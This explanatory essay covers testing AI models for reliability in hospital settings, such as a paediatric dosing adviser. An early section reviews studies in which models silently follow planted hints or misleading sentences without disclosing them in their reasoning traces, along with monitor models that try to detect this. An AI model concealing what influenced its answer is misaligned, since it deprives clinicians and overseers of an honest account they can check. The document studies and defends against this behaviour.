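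The amount of work needed to use a hint makes a large difference to how often models follow it without mentioning it in the trace. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models science questions with either a simple hint that stated the answer or a complex one from which the model had to calculate it. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same options without a hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was only 3 points. With complex hints, silent following fell to near the no-hint level for most models. When a model needs to write out the calculation, it is hard to keep the hint out of the trace. However, the experiment can't rule out that some models simply ignored the complex hints.

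Where a hint appears also affects how often the trace records its influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with clues about a person's preferences, such as their politics. Every model's traces recorded the decision to tailor the answer to the person less often when the clue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 points. Traces also recorded this decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. A hospital whose system retrieves patient records should therefore plant test hints in the records too.

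Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, came closest to the nurse's situation. They added one misleading sentence to medical questions, which either gave fabricated evidence for a wrong option or only asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time with the fabricated evidence and 49% with the assertion alone. The assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of that option by 71 points when it came from an authority and by 4 when it came from the patient.

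The two open models in the study mentioned the misleading sentence in 81–98% of their traces. The responses that users see mentioned it much less often, in 7–90% of cases depending on the model and the type of sentence, and least often when it was a bare assertion. A clinician who reads only the final response would usually see no sign that the misleading sentence had changed it.

### What an unfaithful trace is good for

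*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez and colleagues, argues against relying on traces in general, because a network processes many things in parallel and a single sequence of written steps can capture only part of what led to the answer. The November 2026 version lowers the paper's count of papers that rely on traces being faithful from 244 to 217 out of 1,000. Among medical papers, the count is now 14 out of 35.

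Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the evidence relies too heavily on hint tests. Any written account of a model's computation must leave things out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. To test this, they took traces that a model wrote when given a hint but that never mentioned it, and attached them to the same question without the hint. They then compared the probability of the hinted answer after these traces with its probability after the model's original trace for the unhinted question. Any increase must have come through the trace, because the hint was gone.

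With the professor hint, the probability rose in every combination of small model and task that Zaman and Srivastava tried, so the written steps had carried some of the hint's influence. When they sampled many traces for the same question, some models also became much more likely to mention the professor at least once. One did so within 16 traces almost 90% of the time. But extra samples barely helped the small models with two subtler hints, and a clinician normally reads one trace. If that trace doesn't mention that the 300 mg came from a colleague, a pharmacist can't see it, whether we call the trace incomplete or unfaithful.

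In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offered a different defence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. The researchers treated the trace as a scratchpad and tested whether an observer could tell from it what the model was doing. They gave each model maths problems that were too hard for it, along with a clue to the answer. Of the 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, they found only three where the trace plausibly omitted both that reasoning and any mention of the clue.

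They also had another model read the traces and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of clue use and correctly identified 96.2% of runs without a clue. It did almost as well with simple clues that the traces often failed to mention. A correct answer to a problem the model can't solve looks suspicious when the working doesn't lead to it. The task may also have been easier because the runs with and without clues used different problems, some of which the models could solve unaided.

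Detection is harder when the model could have reached the answer by itself. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a reviewing model with a 5% false-alarm rate caught 46% of the misled answers when it read the larger open model's traces. It caught 78% when given a description of what to look for, though the researchers had written that description using the same data. It caught at most 32% when it saw only the visible responses.

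A trace helped this reviewer considerably but did not help Ghafouri's judges. The two studies planted different faults. A misleading remark affects the reasoning, so its influence may be visible in the trace. A wrong dose or misreported laboratory value shows up when compared with the record, but the agent can repeat the false value in its reasoning as confidently as a true one.

Barez and colleagues accept that traces are useful for communication and monitoring. They recommend testing faithfulness before treating a trace as an explanation, and reporting the result with the claim. This is sound advice for a hospital because the influences it should worry about most, such as a colleague's remark or an old diagnosis copied from note to note, are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down.

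### Matching checks to flaws

| Flaw | A check that can find it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong step leads to a wrong answer | Exact calculation from the record | Following the steps to the answer |
| Sound steps, wrong answer | Following the steps to the answer | Reviewing the steps alone |
| A bad step, right answer | Expert review of each step | Comparing answers with a key |
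| A valid argument that did not produce the answer | Planting a hint | Expert review of each step |
| A missing step | A rule that requires the step | A judge that sees only the answer |
| A value that differs from the record | A rule that compares the two | An AI judge, even with the record |
| An answer that depends on the wording | Asking the reversed question | Reading a single trace |

An organisation should score the trace and the answer separately, whichever checks it chooses. The letter-puzzle models got every step right and almost every answer wrong on one new pair of operations, and the reverse on another. Averaging the two scores would give about 50% in both cases, even though the models needed different repairs.

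## How to map where a model is reliable

Even a perfect check covers only the cases somebody runs it on. The letter-puzzle models failed on strings of unfamiliar length, so their overall score depended almost entirely on which lengths the tester included. Someone approving a model needs to know which kinds of case it handles, which it gets wrong, and where the boundary between them lies.

### Write down the operating range

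Developers of automated cars write an "operational design domain", which lists the conditions in which the car may drive itself. It might allow dry motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h and exclude snow. A language model needs a similar document, its operating range, which describes the inputs and conditions for which an organisation approves it. The organisation has to write this description before testing, because it determines which cases to test.

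Suppose a hospital is considering an AI drug-dosing adviser for its children's wards. The adviser would do five tasks: calculate a dose from a child's weight, convert units, check a dose against the maximum, adjust it for poor kidney function, and set the rate of a drip. Its operating range might include children from one month to 17 years old, 60 named drugs, and English records of up to 40 pages, but exclude premature babies and chemotherapy.

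A nurse, or preferably a program, should be able to tell from each entry whether a case is inside the range. "Records of up to 40 pages" allows this, but "routine cases" doesn't, because staff may learn that a case wasn't routine only after something has gone wrong.

### Choose what to vary

Zhao and colleagues recommend varying the task, the length and the format. A hospital should consider at least four more sources of variation: guidelines change over time, patients on one ward may be much heavier or sicker than those on another, a referral letter may arrive in Spanish, and a child's latest weight may be missing.

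Models differ in which of these changes they handle badly. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school maths problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity, to make 4,473 tests. Six kinds of change left the correct answer the same: rewording, typing errors, new layouts, irrelevant sentences, padding, and instructions that contradicted the task. The seventh made the question unanswerable, so the correct response was to refuse or point out the problem.

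OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, coped with the first five kinds of change at every level. GPT-4o mini broke down at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences. The small open model phi4-mini coped with irrelevant sentences but broke down once typing errors became moderately frequent. Testing phi4-mini only for GPT-4o mini's weakness would therefore have missed its own. All four models broke down at some level of contradictory instructions.

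Missing and impossible data are worth testing separately. The models in Golsefid's study recognised that a question lacked essential information in 92–95% of cases. When a question rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models noticed only 7–8% of the time and otherwise usually carried out the arithmetic. An AI dosing adviser with this weakness might ask for a missing weight, yet calculate a dose for a three-year-old whose record gives her weight as 140 kg. These percentages are approximate because an AI judge scored the responses and Golsefid didn't check its scores against human scores.

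Newer models also have trouble with bad data. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of eight models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, on multi-turn scientific tasks. When the researchers altered the data or statistical evidence, accuracy fell by 34–53 percentage points, but progress through the task fell by less than four. The models kept working and got the wrong result. GPT-5.6 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on unaltered tasks (96.4% against 94.8%) but lost more accuracy when a premise was invalid. A hospital therefore has to repeat its tests when it moves to a newer model, even one with better scores.

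Format can matter for strong models too. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 did significantly worse on Japanese medical licensing exam questions with images than on those without. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on both.

### Decide what counts as unfamiliar

Most developers keep their training data secret, so a hospital can't look up whether a case is out-of-distribution. It has to use a proxy, and every available proxy leaves some uncertainty.

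| Proxy | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Material newer than the training cutoff | The model memorised this text | The text may describe a familiar problem |
| Regenerated templates | The model memorised this exact question | The model may have practised many questions of the same kind |
| Invented rules | The model learned the rule in training | The result may not carry over to real work |
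| Distance from known examples | The case is a near copy of a known one | A tiny change in wording can make a different problem |

To test the models behind their dermatology assistant, Chanda and colleagues created 998 open-ended questions from case reports published in 2025 or later, after the training cutoff of every model tested. Without reference texts, GPT-5 answered 77.1% of a subset of these questions correctly, compared with 92.7% of multiple-choice questions from public benchmarks. Gemma 3, a weaker model, scored 37.5% and 76.9%. The researchers warn against comparing the two scores directly. Open-ended questions are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones, so the novelty of the cases may explain only part of the gap.

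Testing a model on invented rules gives the best assurance that it hasn't seen them before. DataAlchemy does this with letter operations, and a hospital could do it by making up a drug and putting its dosing rule in the prompt. The model can't have memorised the dose, so the test measures whether it follows the rule in the prompt. With a real drug, however, the model may confuse that rule with an older rule it learned in training, and a test with an invented drug wouldn't reveal this.

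Text distance is the easiest proxy for reliability to calculate, but also the easiest to misread. Golsefid measured how much a change altered a question's text as 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. By this measure, HUSP F1 F1 differs from HUSP F1 F2 by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a model trained on the second kind of question failed on the first. Adding a page of harmless notes to a patient's record would produce a much larger distance without changing the problem.

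A hospital can combine these proxies. Recent records from its own wards are the most realistic test, and templates can generate cases in numbers that would take years to collect.

### Build cases with known answers

A template for the dosing adviser might read "the child weighs W kg and the dose is D mg per kg". A program can fill in any number of weights and doses and calculate the right answer for each pair.

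In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for the 100 school maths problems that Golsefid later used. They filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, although the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

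They also pointed out that, across 50 sets of 100 questions, Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Chance alone can produce a gap that large. If a model gets 80% of questions right and its errors fall at random, its best and worst scores on 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18 points.

The average drop is also less certain than it first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change, and for five of those, the effect was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompt formats. This doesn't prove that the other 12 models were robust, because a comparison with only 100 original questions can easily miss a real drop of a few points.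 The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. A hospital can avoid this by drawing the weights in its test questions from those of real patients.

Changing the numbers can still expose serious faults. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Alice in Wonderland (AIW) problem, which gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters one of the brothers has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They asked four versions with different small numbers, at least 30 times each. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, a difference that can't be seen in its average of 48%. Models that failed the question could usually say how many girls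 were in the family, which is also M + 1, so they could read the numbers and do the arithmetic.

Reasoning models did better, but some were still erratic. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek R1 averaged 59%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning traces from the R1 family scored 0.3%, although it got 94% on MATH-500, which has much harder problems. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% across the newer versions of the problem and varied much less. These models are now old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The method works just as well on a new model, and it needs only a template and repeated runs.

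Some changes to a problem should not affect its answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant remarks to their problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the models, such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. In Golsefid's later tests on the same 100 problems, irrelevant sentences made almost no difference to o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to about 68%. A hospital could test the dosing adviser this way by mentioning that the child's brother weighs 31 kg.

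A model that ignores part of the question can pass every test in which the answer should stay the same. Testers therefore also need to make small changes to the question that should change the answer. In another of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, the model has to work out the price of a 60-minute phone call.

| Terms | Correct price |
|---|---|
| $0.60 a minute | $36 |
| The price drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes | $31 |
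| It drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Bills over $10 also get a 25% discount | $18 |

Each added condition of this kind lowered accuracy by more than the last. For the adviser, changing "20 kg" to "20 pounds" should reduce a 300 mg dose to about 136 mg. The fine-tuned clinic model would have failed this test because it recommended 136 mg for both weights.

Another small change is to replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right choice. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with medical exam questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On 68 questions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, although the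 paper's text and table assign these losses to the three models differently.

Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that the models depend on familiar answer patterns. But rejecting every option may be harder than recognising a correct one, and they didn't give the altered questions to doctors for comparison. Later models score 95.6–97.2% on ordinary questions from the Japanese exam, but this doesn't show whether they would also reject four wrong options. The equivalent for the dosing adviser is a case where none of the doses under consideration is safe and it should say so.

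### Cover combinations and repeat the runs

Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. The adviser might convert units correctly in short records and read long records correctly when they need no conversion, but make mistakes when the weight is in pounds in the middle of a long note. The hospital therefore tests each of its five tasks with two record lengths (up to 5 pages, and 20 to 40 pages) and two formats (tables and free text). It scores each of the 20 combinations, called test cells, separately. With 300 cases per cell, it needs 6,000 cases.

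Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Adding two age groups, two languages, and complete or incomplete data would raise the number of cells to 160 and the number of cases to 48,000. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions at least once. Ten well-chosen cells would do that for the original 20, but if only one cell had a fault, they would have only about an even chance of including it. Testing fewer cells this way is reasonable when conditions are unlikely to affect each other, but it is a poor choice where an error could kill a patient.

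The hospital should also run some cases repeatedly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Repeated runs show whether a correct answer was luck, but they don't replace new cases, since running ten cases 30 times produces 300 answers about only ten patients. Cases from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 cases from five templates give a hospital less information than 300 unrelated cases would. Długosz and colleagues therefore treated each template as a unit when they calculated their uncertainty.

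Taking the most common of several answers won't necessarily fix an unreliable cell. On the versions of the Alice question that models usually failed, Nezhurina and colleagues found that the most common answer was wrong.

### Find where reliability changes

The basic result is a success rate for each cell. If a condition varies by degree, such as the length of a record, testers can also look for the point where the model stops being reliable.

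Researchers' definitions of that point can be much too lenient for a hospital. Golsefid places a model's "collapse point" at the first level where its accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on unaltered questions. If an adviser normally gets 98% right, its error rate could rise from 2% to 21% without counting as a collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, use the point where success falls most steeply. Suppose the adviser's success rate is 99.9% at 5 pages, 97% at 10, 90% at 20 and 40% at 40. The steepest fall comes after 20 pages, where the adviser already gets one case in ten wrong. A hospital should instead decide the highest error rate it can accept and find where the adviser exceeds it.

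A fitted curve can help by using the results at all lengths together. A common choice is the logistic curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m)))

Here x is the length in pages, m is the length at which half the answers are wrong, and k controls how sharply success falls. If m is 50 and k is 0.1, the error rate passes 1% at about 4 pages and reaches 50% at 50. Testers see few errors at the safe end of the curve, so its shape there depends heavily on the formula they chose. They should run extra cases around the limit they care about and wherever neighbouring cells give different results. Some changes don't follow a smooth curve. In the Alice question, changing the small numbers took GPT-4's success rate from near 0% to near 100%.

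Testers can also try to predict success in cells they haven't tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that uses 18 scoring guides to rate what each question demands of a model, then compares those demands with the model's abilities. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on dimensions such as quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information. Researchers can then train a second program on the ratings to predict whether the model will answer new questions correctly, including those from unfamiliar benchmarks.

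Finding a weight in a 40-page record and converting it would probably rate fairly high on both of those dimensions, which is a reason to test that cell early. But the predictions can't replace the tests, because the four versions of the Alice question would presumably get almost identical ratings, yet GPT-4 nearly always passed one and failed another.

### When the test is at fault

A badly designed test can put the boundary of a model's reliability in the wrong place. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) set off a long argument about this. The paper tested reasoning models on increasingly large puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need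 255. The researchers collected 25 answers per puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini solved the smaller puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

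*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objects that a correct answer might not fit within the models' output limits. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000, while the limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before this limit, but argues that they may have cut their answers short deliberately, since some wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. They reply that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, which is too early for output limits to explain.

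Lawsen's second objection is harder to answer. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the original test scored every answer as a failure. The revised paper leaves these puzzles out. The models still mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so the correction removes some of the evidence but doesn't overturn the finding.

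Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, add that small errors accumulate over a long solution. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would complete all 8,191 moves of the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi only 44% of the time. But it would complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 97% of the time, so an error rate that low can't explain a collapse at eight disks. A model would need an error rate of about 1.8% per move to succeed only 1% of the time with eight disks. At that rate it would solve five disks only 57% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved those almost perfectly. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen as the puzzles grew.

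The critics also object that the models had no tools. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini run Python code, and it solved River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o had the same tool but gave an invalid solution. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the models' own step-by-step reasoning, and that the standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

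Tests with and without tools are both legitimate, but they measure different systems. A hospital should test the adviser with the tools it will have on the ward. Testing it without a calculator it will have there puts the reliability boundary too low, while testing it with one it won't have puts the boundary too high.

Later experiments avoid some of these faults. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a study that used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, with at most eight disks. Utsho and colleagues gave nine kinds of puzzle to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and still report sharp falls in accuracy as the puzzles get harder. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), however, reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved block-stacking puzzles, and that the length of its reasoning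 grew steadily with the length of the plan, whereas the older models had cut theirs short. The boundary of reliable performance therefore depends on the model and the puzzle, and a result from 2025 is a poor guide to a model released this year.

Leaked test questions can make a model look more reliable than it is. Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice question in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, answered all four versions almost perfectly but did badly on a very similar question that they hadn't yet published. They reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the original question, so a leak could explain Claude's results. But they have no direct evidence of a leak, and a month is very little time for a question to get into a model's training data. A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping its test cases private and writing new ones for each round of testing.

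Wrong answer keys are a more ordinary problem. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a perfect adviser will seem to fail about three of every 300 cases. Altered questions are especially likely to have wrong keys. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of 100 questions after a clinician checked whether "None of the other answers" was correct. Golsefid's automatic checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 altered problems.

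A wrong answer key can also hide an error if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed by hand every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This finds bad keys with little effort, but it misses any mistake that the models share with the key. For the dosing adviser, two pharmacists should work out the answers independently, then recheck all the failures and a random sample of the passes, because correcting the failures alone can only raise the score.

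### The dosing adviser's map

Suppose the hospital runs its 6,000 cases and finds no errors in 19 of the 20 cells. In the remaining cell, where the adviser has to convert units in long free-text records, it gets 24 of 300 cases wrong.

| Cases counted | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 24 of 6,000 | 0.4% |
| All long records | 24 of 3,000 | 0.8% |
| All unit conversions | 24 of 1,200 | 2% |
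| Unit conversions in long records | 24 of 600 | 4% |
| Unit conversions in long free-text records | 24 of 300 | 8% |

A report that the adviser is 99.6% accurate would be true but no help to a nurse with a long free-text record and a weight in pounds. Chance does not explain the cluster, since 24 errors scattered at random would average about one per cell.

The hospital should read the 24 failures before it draws the boundary. They may share a narrower feature, such as a record that gives two weights in different units. It should then write new cases with and without that feature to check whether it causes the failures. It also needs cases between 5 and 20 pages long, which are inside the operating range but untested. The 19 clean cells may still contain errors, since 300 cases can easily miss a rare error.

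## What a passed test guarantees

With a few assumptions, the hospital can calculate how high the adviser's error rate could still be in the 19 test cells where it made no errors. It is much harder to conclude anything about untested kinds of cases.

### What tests can do

A single failure proves that a fault exists, unless the answer key is wrong. After the DataAlchemy model wrongly answered HFCU to the question HUSP F1 F1, no number of correct answers could show that it always followed the question.

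Tests can also show which of two versions is better. Suppose two versions of the adviser answer the same 300 cases. On 10 cases only version A is wrong, on 2 only version B is wrong, and on the rest both are right or both are wrong. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 4% of comparisons. So B is probably better for cases of this kind.

Finally, a test can put an upper confidence bound on the error rate, which is the highest rate still compatible with the results at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%.

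### The bound from a clean test

Suppose the adviser gets a share p of cases wrong, and the test cases are independent random draws from the cases it will handle on the ward. It gets each case right with probability 1 − p, so it gets n cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of 300 cases without an error is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A system with that error rate would therefore make at least one error in 300 cases about 95% of the time, so a hospital that sees none can rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence.

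The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean test has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes the bound close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

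A good system can often fail a test that allows no errors. An adviser with an error rate of 0.05%, half the rate in the third row, would get through 2,995 cases without an error only 22% of the time. A hospital can allow for an occasional error by testing more cases. To rule out an error rate of 1%, it needs 473 cases if it accepts one error, instead of 299 if it accepts none. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 11% on the error rate for the cell in which the adviser got 24 of 300 cases wrong.

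The 95% describes how often the test catches a bad system. It is not the probability that this adviser's error rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the hospital believed beforehand. If the hospital initially treated every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after n clean cases, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean cases, the chance of another 300 is about 50%, and the chance of another 30,000 is about 1%. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for a good model, but a busy hospital may give tens of thousands of doses in a year, and 300 clean cases give little reason to expect the adviser to be right about all of them.

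The 1.0% bound also applies to only one cell at a time. If all 20 cells had an error rate of 1%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them showed no errors by luck. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, the hospital can divide the 5% risk of a wrong bound equally among the cells, which leaves 0.25% for each. The bound for a cell with no errors then becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/300), or about 2.0%. Lowering it to 1% would take 597 error-free cases per cell, nearly 12,000 in all.

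### Related cases and the wrong mix

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 cases in a cell come from five templates, with 60 cases each. If the adviser gets either all or none of the cases from a template right, the hospital has in effect tested only five independent cases, and the bound rises from 1.0% to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

Most tests fall between these extremes. A common approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r to estimate how many independent cases they equal, where m is the number of cases per template and r is the correlation between results from the same template. With 60 cases per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 cases count as about 43 independent ones, and the bound is about 7%. The hospital can't estimate r from a clean test, because the correlation shows only when some cases fail. The safest remedy is to use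 many more templates with fewer cases each.

The bound also holds only for the mix of cases in the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If the adviser had answered all 6,000 cases correctly, the bound on its overall error rate would be 0.05%, but only for a ward where all 20 kinds of case are equally common.

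Staff habits can change the mix of cases too. If nurses work out the easy doses themselves and consult the adviser only about hard ones, even a random sample of the ward's past records will be easier than the cases the adviser receives.

### A bound for unfamiliar inputs

Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem about the step from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. Zhao and colleagues use it as the theoretical basis for their view that the distance from the training data governs how well a chain of thought works. In words and symbols, it is:

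error on new inputs ≤ error on the training examples + 2B × distance + B × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

B is the largest possible loss on one input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then B is 1 and both errors are ordinary error rates. The last term accounts for chance in the draw of the n training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

The distance is the total variation distance between the training inputs and the new ones, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of inputs. If free-text records make up 10% of the training data and 40% of the ward's cases, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.3.

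The factor of 2 is unnecessary. The proof uses a general rule for quantities that range from −B to B, but the loss ranges only from 0 to B, which is half as wide. Subtracting B/2 from every loss moves it into the range from −B/2 to B/2 without changing the difference between the two averages. The rule then gives 2 × B/2 × distance, which is B × distance.

This tighter version can't be improved in general. Suppose the model gets every table right and every free-text record wrong. Its error rate is then 10% on the training mix and 40% on the ward, a rise of exactly 0.3. The published version would allow an error rate of up to 70% on the ward.

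With the factor of 2, the bound rules nothing out once the distance reaches 0.5, because the middle term alone then equals B, the largest possible loss. The tighter version excludes some outcomes until the distance reaches 1, but that doesn't make it useful for approving a dosing system, because it can guarantee an error rate below 1% only if the distance is below 0.01.

Total variation distance also counts every difference, whether or not it matters for the task. If the hospital adds a new heading to all its records, no new record exactly matches an old one, so the distance is 1 even if the heading is harmless. The same is true of many DataAlchemy tests. Four-letter questions never overlap with five-letter or six-letter ones, so the distance is 1 in both cases. It was also 1 when models trained on F1 F2 were tested on F2 F1 and got every answer right.

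At that distance, the theorem allows any error rate from 0% to 100%, so it can't explain why the letter-puzzle models failed. An upper bound on error limits how badly a model can do, but a loose bound isn't evidence that the model will do badly.

The luck term has a more serious flaw. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to stray from the true average. The inequality requires the model to be fixed before anyone draws the examples, but Zhao and colleagues apply it to the examples that shaped the model. A program that memorised a million training questions and guessed on everything else would have a training error of zero. The theorem would then wrongly imply almost no error on new questions from the same source.

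Fresh test cases fix this. With 300 clean ones, the luck term at 95% confidence is √(ln 20/600), or about 7.1%. This is a much weaker guarantee than the zero-failure bound of 1.0%, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for high error rates as well as low ones.

The hospital would still need to know the distance, which it can't measure for a commercial model with secret training data. Publishing the data wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Long texts almost never repeat word for word, so even two samples of records from the same ward would have hardly any text in common, and a simple comparison would put them close to the maximum distance apart.

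### The "failure threshold"

Another theorem in the same paper describes a level of novelty beyond which success supposedly collapses. Zhao and colleagues give each question a novelty score T by adding one positive weight for each unfamiliar letter, another for each unfamiliar operation, and a third if the combination of operations is new. The theorem states that when T is above a positive threshold τ, the probability of a fully correct response is at most e^(−κ(T − τ)), where κ is a positive constant that sets how fast this limit falls as T rises.

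The proof defines the threshold as τ = ln(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the success rate on familiar questions. A success rate can't exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive and τ is at most zero. With a success rate of 90% and κ at 0.5, for example, τ is about −0.21. The novelty score is never negative, so even a completely familiar question is above this threshold. One could replace τ with any positive number, because that only loosens the limit, but the number chosen wouldn't mark a point where anything changes.

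The exponential decline is an assumption. The proof starts from a model in which every new element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, independently of the others. If the factor is 0.5, the chance of success falls to 50% with one new element, 25% with two and 12.5% with three. The rest of the proof only rewrites this decline in terms of T.

Experiments give no reason to expect the same factor across systems and kinds of novelty. It was about 0.0001 for a new pair of operations in DataAlchemy, but about 0.84 for a new chain of familiar links in the biography experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Someone would have to measure the factor for each system and each kind of novelty, and those measurements would be more useful than the theorem. Zhao and colleagues are more open about their formula for length, which they call a modelling assumption with a width fitted to data.

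### Very rare failures

For some uses, even one error in 3,000 is far too many. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, which may be allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

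They also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows so much. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

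Engineers can often predict untested cases from physical tests, since a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will normally carry 30. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, so a program can work for inputs of 20 kg and 21 kg but fail at 20.5 kg. GPT-4's erratic results on the Alice question suggest that language models lack it too.

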